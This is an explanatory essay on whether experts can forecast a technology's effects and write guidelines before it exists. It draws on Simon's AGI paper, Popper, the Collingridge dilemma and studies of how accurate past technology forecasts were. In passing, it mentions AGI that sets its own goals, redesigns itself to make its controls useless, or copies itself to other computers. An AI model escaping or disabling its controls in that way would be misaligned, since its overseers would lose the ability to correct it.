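# Can specialists predict a technology's impact and prepare guidelines before it exists?

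## What the claim says and where it comes from

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a new machine or technique will be able to do, when it will arrive and how fast it will spread. Anticipatory ethics studies a technology's ethical issues while engineers are still developing it, in order to shape the result. Both assume that people who know a field can say something useful about an unfinished technology. The philosopher James Moor made a general case for early ethical work in a 2005 essay. In 2019 Charles J. Simon, a software developer who runs an AI company in Washington, applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most thinking tasks. He thought specialists could predict enough about AGI to lay the groundwork for guidelines before anyone built it.

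A committee writing those guidelines in 2019 would have had no AGI to examine. An essay from the World Economic Forum (2018) described most AI of the time as narrow, and its example of an unusually general system was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had mastered Go, chess and shogi. The committee's members might not have agreed that there was anything to write about, since the same essay named two researchers, Selmer Bringsjord and Drew McDermott, who thought it impossible for AI to outsmart humanity. There was also little formal research to draw on. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) searched three databases in August 2020 and identified 16 peer-reviewed journal articles on AGI risk, half of them philosophical discussions. They excluded books and conference papers, so the committee would have had more to read, but little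 of it would have been systematic study.

Some committees did write about AGI at the time, but only briefly. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) called for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for consultation. A summary of the European guidelines by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) lists AGI that improves itself repeatedly and without supervision under "potential longer-term concerns". A developer who read either passage would have learned that AGI deserved attention, but very little about what to do in practice. This leaves open whether a committee could have written anything more definite, and whether doing so would have helped anyone.

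### The argument in four steps

The case for writing guidelines in advance has four steps, and evidence can bear on each of them separately.

1. Full foresight is impossible. Nobody can know in advance all the important uses and effects of a technology, and when they will come.
2. Specialists can still make informed predictions, which are partial, reasoned statements that can turn out right or wrong and that do better than guessing.
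3. These predictions are enough to write guidelines.
4. Guidelines written early do more good than guidelines written late.

The first step of the argument is a concession that few people dispute. Any of the later steps can fail while the others hold. For example, an engineer in the 1890s might have made an informed and correct prediction that motor carriages would soon outrun horses. A town council deciding how wide to build its streets might still have had no use for it, because the council needed to know the number of cars, which does not follow from their speed. Even if the council also had a good estimate of the number and widened the streets, the wider streets might have attracted traffic that nobody planned for, and a council that waited ten years might have chosen better. Acting early could therefore do harm even when the prediction was sound and sufficient for a rule.

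Each part of the claim also needs different evidence. Track records show whether specialists predict better than chance. Comparing old guidelines with later events shows whether their predictions are good enough to base guidelines on. The advantage of acting early is the hardest to establish, because we can rarely compare the same technology in the same society under early and late rules.

People want early rules because they fear that late ones will not work. This is half of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown and hard to change once they are known. McLean and colleagues report a stronger version of this argument for AGI, that developers will have only one chance to manage it properly because the first system could redesign itself and leave its original controls useless. They conclude that researchers need to develop controls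 now. Salmon, Hancock and Carden (2019) had already called for the same urgency in *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*. This reasoning supports starting early only if somebody can already tell which controls would work.

### Simon's version

The paper that gave the claim its name is Simon's *Ethics and Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). He presented it in November 2019 near Boston, at a symposium on technology and society run by the engineers' association IEEE. Its subtitle, "Technological Prediction as a Groundwork for Guidelines", puts the middle of the argument into one phrase. The public record of the six-page paper gives bibliographic details and no abstract, so his reasoning has to come from neighbouring works, chiefly a journal article of the same year, Simon's *Will computers revolt?*

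Simon uses goals to connect engineering knowledge to prediction. He observes that programmers cannot write explicit instructions for every situation, so they build programs that learn. A learning program repeats behaviour that moves it toward its goals and becomes less likely to repeat behaviour that moves it away. Simon infers that what the system does is "entirely the consequence of the goals". If he is right, people can predict the system's behaviour by knowing its goals and steer it by choosing them. His main guideline is therefore that developers should give AGI goals about being pleasant, useful and safe. He thinks it would be foolish to give it human goals such as possessiveness or retaliation.

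The inference is loose, because someone who knows that a chess program aims to win can predict that it will usually win but not which moves it will make. A guideline for AGI would be about its specific actions, which correspond to the moves. Simon partly grants this, writing that the content of such machines depends on their training and that a machine "we couldn't predict" remains possible, since many technologies have had unintended and unfortunate consequences.

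He wants to act early because he thinks that is when people will have control. He expects the first AGI systems to be few, supervised by people and dependent on them for defence, and later generations to set their own goals. He holds the people in charge of an early machine responsible for it, as a driver is responsible for a car.

Simon came closest to stating the general argument in a Digital Trends essay adapted from his 2018 book, *Computers will soon outsmart us. Does that make an A.I. rebellion inevitable?* He wrote that "with an understanding of how AGI will work, we can predict future pitfalls", and that avoiding them will then be possible. A few lines earlier, he said that all of his scenarios assume appropriate safeguards. This is circular, because people are supposed to use the predictions to choose safeguards, but the predictions already assume that those safeguards exist. Simon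 could avoid the problem by making two forecasts, one with a given safeguard and one without it, which a committee could then compare. He mostly gives only the first. When he considers a safeguard that might be missing, an "off" switch, he says that one can only hope programmers will make it a priority.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) had reasoned this way about AGI before him, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI and accepted "a certain irreducible uncertainty", but they denied that the only choices were to hold back development or plunge into the unknown. One of their recommendations, as listed by McLean and colleagues, is that the early stages of self-improvement should go relatively slowly and with a lot of human involvement. Their title is more modest than Simon's conclusion, since biasing an outcome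 is less than avoiding the pitfalls.

### What a prediction can be about

The US National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance or rate of diffusion of a machine, material or technique. This definition covers the technology and its spread but not its effects on the people around it, which are what matter for most guidelines.

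Forecasts about a technology can concern its capabilities, timing or impact. A capability forecast predicts what the technology will be able to do, for example that a petrol engine will carry four people at thirty miles an hour. A timing forecast gives a date for a capability or a use, such as the year by which most households will own a car. An impact forecast predicts effects on people, institutions or values. Traffic jams and suburbs are both impacts of the car, but suburbs are harder to foresee because they require people to rearrange their lives around the car and builders to follow them. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl had the difference between capability and impact in mind in 1968 when he passed on the remark that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam", a line retold in The New World's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile*.

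A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. Someone who foresaw the traffic jam but expected it thirty years too early would have misled a bond investor but still helped a street planner. Simon's own publicity mixes these kinds of forecast. In the notice for his talk, *AI Expert Charles Simon Speaking in Boston, Nov 15,16* (2019), he listed questions that needed immediate attention. Whether AGI will become smarter than humans is a question about capability. Whether it will replace human workers, what to do about the unemployment, and whether people will lose control are questions about impact. An earlier release, ExpertClick's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2019), has nearly the same list but adds "and when" to the question about intelligence, which makes it a question about timing too.

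Predictions also differ in whether they depend on a condition. "Cars will choke the city centre" is unconditional. "If a car comes to cost less than a year's wages, cars will choke the city centre" is a conditional prediction, and whoever makes it does not have to believe that cheap cars are coming. The two are related by a standard formula:

P(effect) = P(effect | capability) × P(capability) + P(effect | no capability) × P(no capability)

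Suppose the council's advisers put the chance of cheap cars within twenty years at 10 percent, the chance of traffic jams if they come at 80 percent, and the chance of jams without them, from carts and trams, at 5 percent. The unconditional chance of jams is then 0.08 + 0.045, or 12.5 percent. A council that sees only this figure will probably do nothing, but one that also sees the 80 percent can draft a parking rule and hold it until the price of cars falls to a stated level. That fall in price would be the rule's trigger, meaning the observable event that brings a prepared rule into force. The rule could still work even if the advisers were quite wrong about the 10 percent.

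This makes conditional prediction attractive for AGI, because people disagreed about whether and when it would arrive far more than a committee could settle. But if the condition is never met, nobody finds out whether the prediction was any good. People also have to recognise when the condition has been met, which is difficult for AGI because definitions differ. In his journal article, Simon defines AGI as systems that can do the majority of human thinking tasks at least as well as an average person. In the August release, it means computers that "equal or exceed human intelligence", and in the November notice, computers that exceed it. McLean and colleagues introduce it as AI expected to exceed human intelligence "in every aspect". A machine could meet the first definition years before the last, so a rule that comes into force "when AGI arrives" would start at a different time under each.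 Of the 16 articles McLean and colleagues reviewed, 13 referred to generic AGI systems without describing a specific function. A narrower condition, such as a system that can copy itself to another computer without help, would be easier to check.

### Guidelines, "before" and specialists

A guideline can be a broad principle, a rule that a profession sets for its members, a law or a company's policy for its own products. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped the principles and guidelines for ethical AI that companies, research institutions and public bodies had issued over the previous five years, while people still disagreed about what "ethical AI" meant. Different kinds of guideline need very different amounts of foresight. "Drivers must not endanger others" requires almost none, because it applies to any vehicle. A speed limit requires some idea of how fast cars go and how quickly they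 stop. A town plan that reserves land for car parks requires a forecast of the car's impact, and a mistake in the forecast will affect the town for decades.

The claim that predictions suffice for guidelines is trivially true if any guideline counts. A fair test must count only guidelines that rule out something somebody would otherwise have done. The Beijing clause on AGI hardly passes. Its drafters seem to have understood this, because the same document calls for more specific and detailed guidelines for particular fields of application.

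"Before" can also mean several things. It can mean before any working version exists, before wide use, or before entrenchment, when a technology is so built into society that changing it is slow and costly. For the car, these points are the first working motor carriage, the first decade in which ordinary families buy cars, and the time when people can no longer get to work without one. Guidelines written in the middle period can draw on accidents that have already happened. A single IEEE project covered both technology that did not yet exist and technology that did. The first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* has a committee section on the safety of AGI and superintelligence, neither of which existed. The later first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* justifies guidelines on the grounds that autonomous and intelligent systems are becoming pervasive, which is an argument about technology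 already on the market. Success with guidelines for existing technology is weak evidence for Simon's claim, since he wanted guidelines before the machine existed.

Simon's authority as a specialist comes from engineering. The author's note to his journal article cites nearly fifty years of developing hardware and software, along with degrees in electrical engineering and computer science, as the background that lets him extrapolate to future development. This is the right sort of background for forecasting a technology's capabilities. Someone who understands engines can say how far a car will go on a tank of fuel. But whether families will use that range to live twenty miles from work depends on wages, land prices, roads and what the neighbours do, which knowledge of engines doesn't cover. The New World gives the example of the contraceptive pill, which arrived as a convenient method of family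 planning and went on to alter sexual behaviour well beyond the family.

Simon runs into this limit himself. He writes that people can program AGI's motivations but cannot control those of the people or corporations that first create it, and he considers misuse by such owners a greater danger than peaceful coexistence with the machines. He leaves it to economists to say what money will mean once machines do all the work. China Daily reported a blunter remark by Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in evaluating the long-term socioeconomic impacts of what they make.

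One response is to bring in people who study behaviour. Iyad Rahwan and his team in Berlin propose experiments in which volunteers use simulated versions of near-future technologies while researchers observe what they do. Another is to limit how far ahead specialists try to predict. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends prediction within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and the society that will receive it. On this view, specialists need both kinds of knowledge, and the weaker of the two limits how far they can predict. Lazar leaves open whether transformative AI falls within the horizon.

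## Why full foresight is impossible

Simon, Goertzel and Pitt all conceded that foresight has limits, but none of them supported this with a general argument. Philosophers and sociologists have offered several. The scope of these arguments matters because one that ruled out even partial prediction would leave a committee with nothing to base its guidelines on.

### Popper on the growth of knowledge

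The philosopher Karl Popper was arguing against Marxists and others who believed that history follows laws toward a fixed end, a belief he called historicism. He outlined his refutation in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, and naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, reproduces its five steps. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
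2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. No scientific theory of historical development can therefore support such predictions.
5. Historicism therefore has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about scientific knowledge. Popper defended this claim briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If an engineer in 1890 had written a correct and justified account of how to build a jet engine, that knowledge would have existed in 1890 and not been discovered later. Popper accepted that this short defence was not a proof. He developed a longer argument, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia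 of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he inferred that a whole society cannot do so either.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper gets his conclusion from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has any of it now, but this doesn't show that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The objection seems right, but it does little to support full foresight, because the article also accepts that past discoveries surprised people and that future ones probably will too. The claim that full foresight is impossible then rests on long experience instead of logic, which is enough for a committee deciding what to rely on.

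Even if the argument is sound, some prediction remains possible. Mises Wire points out that we could know some of the important developments in future history without knowing all of them. People in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set, and a general idea of television is enough to write a rule about what broadcasters may show to children. Popper himself said that his argument did not refute every kind of social prediction. It applies only as far as new knowledge influences the outcome, and he exempted theories, such as those in economics, that say what will happen under stated conditions. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, vmasrani observes that people predict one another's behaviour all the time, so it can hardly be impossible.

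The argument applies even to a technology whose scientific basis is already known, such as the petrol car in 1908. That year the MP Harold Cox complained in Parliament that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces (Hansard, 1908). Anyone standing beside a road could have predicted that more cars would raise more dust. Scientists also knew the basic mechanism by which carbon dioxide warms the planet, so a chemist with a good estimate of future traffic could have predicted some warming. But nobody could have derived photochemical smog from the science of 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, recounts how Arie Haagen-Smit discovered in the 1950s that car exhaust produces it, and by what process. It also gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, whose effect on the ozone layer Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s.

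Popper's argument therefore has to be applied to each effect separately. Specialists who know how a machine works still can't predict harm from a mechanism that nobody has discovered. The argument is much weaker when the mechanism is known, though later inventions could still change how many people use the machine or how much harm it does.

Popper also explained why astronomers can predict eclipses but nobody can predict revolutions. Astronomers combine a conditional prediction, "if X, then Y", with a statement that X holds, and so reach the unconditional prediction that Y will happen. Over long periods this works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system, and society is none of these.

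This leaves room for conditional predictions about society, but Popper accepted only those that follow from scientific laws. He denied that trends could replace laws, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Technical progress was one of his examples of a trend that people mistake for a law. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1959) found this inconclusive, arguing that knowledge changes history only once a society accepts it, and that acceptance depends on needs and capabilities that people can observe as tendencies and project forward. Popper granted that trends can be useful in practice, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks, but a forecaster cannot deduce how long a particular trend will last.

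### The Collingridge dilemma

Popper's argument is about knowledge in general, while David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, asked how ignorance affects people who want to control a particular technology. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes the dilemma from his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but later "control has become costly and slow".

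Collingridge illustrated the information problem with the Green Revolution, a campaign in the 1950s and 1960s to raise farm output with new technology, especially in developing countries. Ribeiro, Shapira and colleagues (2020) retell the case in *Considering the dilemma of societal alignment*. The planners' capability forecast was right, since total output of food and protein rose as they intended. But they had also intended to improve the nutrition of the very poor, and their impact forecast was wrong because most of the benefits went to farmers who already had access to credit, machinery, extra land and labour. Collingridge thought that the planners sincerely wanted to help but did not understand how their products would interact with the society using them.

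The case is weaker evidence that nobody could have known in advance. A village moneylender in 1955 could probably have said which farmers would be able to pay for new seed and fertiliser. Some of the ignorance that looks unavoidable at the start of a technology is confined to its designers, who can reduce it by asking other people.

The problem of power arises because people build their lives and businesses around a technology, and the companies and workers who depend on it resist changes that would cost them money. Genus and Stirling list features that Collingridge thought made a technology especially hard to change: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and large irrigation schemes. A city can replace a faulty bus timetable within weeks, but it has to rehouse the tenants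 before it can fix a faulty tower block.

The history of leaded petrol does not fit the dilemma neatly. At a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, when companies were first marketing the fuel widely, many experts warned of its likely health effects. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the phase-out began only in the 1970s. Control failed even though the information existed while the technology was young, so better foresight would not have been enough without somebody willing and able to act on it.

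Scholars disagree about how strictly to take the dilemma. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an exchange in which Alfred Nordmann called it a "real dilemma" and thought it hubris to claim a solution. David Guston defended its robustness but conceded that it was "not the soundest of all logical dilemmas". Ribeiro and colleagues read it as a difficult situation that calls for practical action. Collingridge's later recommendations for keeping technologies easy to change support this reading. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies and questions three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power.

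The record of regulation is the best evidence that the dilemma is a tendency and not a law. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety policy and concludes that experience refutes the extreme version, which holds that adequate control is impossible. One reason is that a new technology can carry familiar risks. A factory with a new design still burns fuel and emits pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators can apply existing rules. Controls often arrive late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, but according to the article, the controls did catch up.

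Nuclear power is a harder test, since Collingridge saw it as the strongest example of his dilemma. Engineers could not fully calculate the risks in advance, but a small number of sites, skilled operators and several layers of backup made strict control possible. The article puts projected radiation deaths among the public at about zero for the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. For Chernobyl, it gives roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths. By comparison, it attributes 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010 alone to coal-fired electricity. The article adds that a few decades may be too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are rare. It also lists nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons as serious unresolved risks.

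The tension is strongest when the harm comes from a newly discovered mechanism, when the harm depends heavily on how people respond, or when the technology is a loose collection of capabilities under one name. The article puts artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology in the last group. The record therefore gave a committee writing rules for AGI in 2019 less reason for confidence than it would give one writing rules for a new kind of factory.

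### Users, audiences and moral standards

Designers do not decide what people will do with their inventions. When Thomas Edison listed uses for his phonograph in 1878, he put dictation first and playing music further down, but customers used it more for music. *Social Control of Technological Risks* predicts that this uncertainty will be greatest for general capabilities with many possible uses. It gives the example of smartphones, which have affected road safety and the social and sexual behaviour of adolescents. A complete forecast would have to anticipate the choices of millions of users, many of them reacting to what other users had done.

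Some responses to a technology remain predictable despite repurposing. People who buy more efficient cars tend to drive more because each mile costs them less, and this cancels up to a third of the fuel saving. An analyst who has measured the effect for one generation of cars can allow for it in the next. Edison's list also included music. He was wrong about which use would matter most, but a lawyer who read the list in 1878 could have started thinking about composers' rights.

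A forecast can also change the behaviour it describes. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account in two essays. In 1948 he described a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1936 he had discussed the opposite case, a prediction that defeats itself. Marx had predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Merton argued that socialists who preached this prediction encouraged workers to organise, which slowed both trends.

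Collingridge found a self-fulfilling forecast in energy policy, which he called the "hedging circle". Planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more energy, and the forecast comes true. Genus and Stirling explain that this makes expanding the existing system look safer than investing in efficiency. It also makes forecasting skill harder to test, since an influential planner can have an excellent record without having foreseen anything. Conversely, a specialist who predicts a disaster and persuades everyone to prevent it will look wrong afterwards.

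A public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Suppose 60,000 cars would enter a city on a holiday if nobody published a forecast, and that for every 1,000 cars in a published forecast, 500 drivers stay at home. A forecast of 60,000 would bring only 30,000 cars, but a forecast of 40,000 would keep 20,000 away and bring exactly 40,000. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions. But the forecaster has to know how people will react, and there is little evidence of that for a technology nobody has used yet. A conditional warning avoids part of this difficulty. "If nobody removes the lead from petrol, it will harm children" remains true even if companies respond to the warning by removing the lead.

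The hardest obstacle to writing ethical guidelines is that technologies can change the moral standards by which people judge them. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues call this techno-moral change. For example, before the mechanical ventilator, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and doctors rarely had to ask which event was death. The ventilator could keep such a person breathing. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat the permanent loss of brain function as death, and surgeons could then take organs from a patient whose heart was still beating. Most doctors in 1940 would have called that killing, and a guideline based on their standards would have forbidden a practice that many countries now accept.

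Popper's argument also applies here because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes, the knowledge he had in mind can include ethical ideas. Somebody could correctly predict every physical and social effect of a technology and still not know whether people fifty years later would welcome them. Specialists judging distant effects therefore can't treat present standards as fixed. Standards may not all be equally unstable, though, and the rule against poisoning children has outlasted many technologies. Later standards also aren't necessarily better. If a technology helped make people approve of it, their approval is weak evidence that their grandparents were wrong to object.

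### Long stories and lists of hazards

These obstacles do more damage to some forecasts than to others, and a little arithmetic shows why. The figures that follow are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that in 1900 somebody predicts that cars will become cheap, that governments will pave the roads, that ordinary families will buy cars, that builders will put up suburbs, and that shops will leave the town centre. Give each step an 80 percent chance and treat the steps as independent. The chance that the whole story comes true is

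0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent.

Each step was likely on its own, but the whole story is twice as likely to be wrong as right. With ten such steps, the chance that the story comes true falls to about 11 percent. Adding detail can make a story easier to believe even though it makes the story less likely to come true.

Now suppose that another forecaster gives the council a list of five independent hazards: crashes, traffic jams, poisonous fumes, ruined road surfaces and neighbourhoods cut in two by main roads. Each has only a 30 percent chance, so each will probably not happen. The chance that none of them happens is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.17. The chance of at least one is therefore

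1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent.

The figure for the list is high partly because "at least one of these will happen" is a weak claim. Popper held that the more informative a statement is, the less probable it is, and the council can't learn from this one which hazard to expect. On average one or two of the five will occur, so most of the preparations will turn out to be unnecessary. With a 30 percent chance of each hazard, preparing for one is still worthwhile on average if it costs less than 30 percent of the loss it would prevent. Drafting a speed limit easily meets that test, but rebuilding the town centre might not.

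Both results depend on the steps and hazards being independent, which they seldom are. If cheap cars made all the later steps certain, the long story would have an 80 percent chance of coming true. If all five hazards had a single cause and always occurred together, the chance of any occurring would be 30 percent. Real cases usually lie between these extremes. The list of hazards can also be incomplete. Nobody in 1908 could have listed photochemical smog and explained how it forms, however many specialists the council had consulted.

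Together, these arguments rule out knowing all the important uses and effects of a technology in advance. They do not rule out partial prediction, and they suggest that it should work best where the mechanism is familiar, the forecast horizon is short and little depends on what users choose to do. Only comparing specialists' forecasts with what happened can show how often they are right, even under those conditions.

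## How accurate specialists' technology forecasts have been

Several researchers have checked old technology forecasts and found success rates ranging from 3 percent to 76 percent. Much of that spread comes from which forecasts they chose and how they scored them, so the rates mean little without details of the methods.

### Four checks on old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts later judged the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). Each expert gave every forecast a mark from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for an absurd one, and a forecast passed if its average mark was 2 or lower (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year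 2000”*). About 45 percent passed. Cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best rated, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found a much better record. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a news magazine article and a war novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments, usually scoring a forecast 0 for false or 1 for true but sometimes giving partial credit. The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information were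 the most accurate. The 38 forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports a far worse record. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts. The study tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and where it was published, affected its accuracy. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect, with greater accuracy for quantitative than qualitative methods and for shorter horizons.

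The consultancy Arb Research scored predictions that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made in their non-fiction (Leech, 2022, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*). None of the three was a professional forecaster. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), gives the results for predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Of those that Arb could mark as clearly right or wrong, Asimov got 44 percent right, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent.

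### Why the scores differ so much

The studies defined success differently, and the definition can determine whether a forecast counts as correct. Muehlhauser's 2019 review of this literature for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research and charities, quotes a 1972 prediction that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The concentration was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. A strict reader would call the forecast wrong, but it would be right under the rule that Fye and colleagues used. They accepted any event that came within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the stated year. For this 28-year forecast, that meant 8.4 years either way, so the window ran from 1991 to 2008.

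The same rule gave short-range forecasts a very small margin of error. A forecast made in 1998 about an event in 2000 had to be right to within about seven months. Long-range forecasts succeeded less often, only 14 percent of the time, even though the rule allowed them to be off by years.

But the rule also failed forecasts whose events came early. Suppose somebody predicted in 1996 that armies would have a laser-guided tank shell by 2020, and the first such shell passed its tests in 2005. Fye's window for this 24-year forecast would open only in late 2012, so the forecast would fail. Kott and Perconti would score it as true, because they asked whether the technology was ready by 2020. They counted it as ready if somebody had tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. Nobody had to have bought it in quantity.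 Their 0.76 therefore mostly measures how well forecasters predicted capabilities, with a generous deadline, while Fye's 14 percent measures how often they got the timing right.

Kott and Perconti also removed conditions and uncertainty from the forecasts. If a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 provided that some line of research went well, they changed this to say that it would be available. This penalized careful forecasters when the research failed, and gave too much credit to those who had only said "possible" when it succeeded. The final list also contains contradictory forecasts. One is that ground vehicles and aircraft will not have laser weapons, and another is that a laser on an aircraft will be able to destroy an enemy aircraft. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns contradict each other in the same way. Each pair was almost bound to produce one success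 and one failure.

The choice of judges could also have affected the results. The army's scientists held senior posts in military research and may have been inclined to view its progress favorably. They also judged the forecasts about two years before 2020. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than an average, and gave extra weight to whoever knew the field best. When the two researchers asked instead whether a forecast had pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising, the success rate rose to 89 percent. That question is useful to someone who runs a laboratory, but it is an easy test, because research can stay promising for fifty years without the forecast coming true.

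Every study also has to exclude forecasts that nobody can check, such as "robots will become more important." New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes this filtering in an extended version of the project behind Fye's paper. Analysts found 2,279 forecasts in 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055.

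Accuracy scores also leave out inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a far more profound limitation than the vagueness of their material. A forecaster who made three safe predictions in 1970 and never thought of the internet could have a perfect score. For a committee writing guidelines, missing an invention could be worse than a few false alarms, because the committee would have no rules for it.

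Some forecasts are much easier than others. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 bets out of 23. In a 2022 review of futurists, the programmer Dan Luu explains that Caplan mostly waits for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then bets against it. This is good judgement, but it will seldom give advance notice of a big change. Arb tried to allow for difficulty by rating each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend to go on). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. The ratings were guesses, made decades later, about what had seemed obvious at the time.

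### Vague words and missing probabilities

Muehlhauser concluded in 2019 that it is hard to learn much of value from past long-range forecasting exercises. His first complaint is that some forecasts were worded too vaguely. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true early if wide access means thousands of people, but long after 1991 if it means billions. Another forecast from 1964 was that there would be "reliable" weather forecasts, with no definition of how often a reliable one may be wrong.

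Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000, but the sources researchers later found gave different figures, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser found that in many exercises nobody had planned to check the forecasts, and as far as he could tell, neither the organisers nor the funders of even the best-known exercises ever did. Organisers rarely had forecasters compete on the same questions, so nobody could tell which person or method was better. Without a proper experiment, it is hard to say why one group of forecasts was more accurate than another. For example, quantitative methods might have done better in Fye's data because people use them on technologies that are easier to predict.

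To avoid some of these problems, Open Philanthropy paid for a new study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, in which Mullins (2018) set out to verify at least 400 long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which often gave odd verdicts. One forecast in its files, for example, was that 52 percent of German women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The date when employment first reached 52 percent is a poor test of that forecast, which was about the level in a single year. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

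Muehlhauser's other two complaints are that forecasters seldom gave probabilities and that nobody had a baseline to compare their forecasts with. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Nobody can check this for a forecaster who writes only "likely" or "possible". Kahn and Wiener came closer to giving a number than most. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, with odds no better than five to one, or 83 percent. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given each of the main 100 more than 83 percent and that they were hugely overconfident, though he admits that they can be read in other ways.

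The Brier score turns such a record into one number. It is the average of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the worst possible score is 1. Suppose Kahn and Wiener gave each of their 100 innovations a 90 percent chance and 45 of them came true. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Their score is

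(45 × 0.01 + 55 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.45.

Someone who knew nothing and gave every innovation a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25, which is much better. The list would therefore have been more useful with more modest probabilities.

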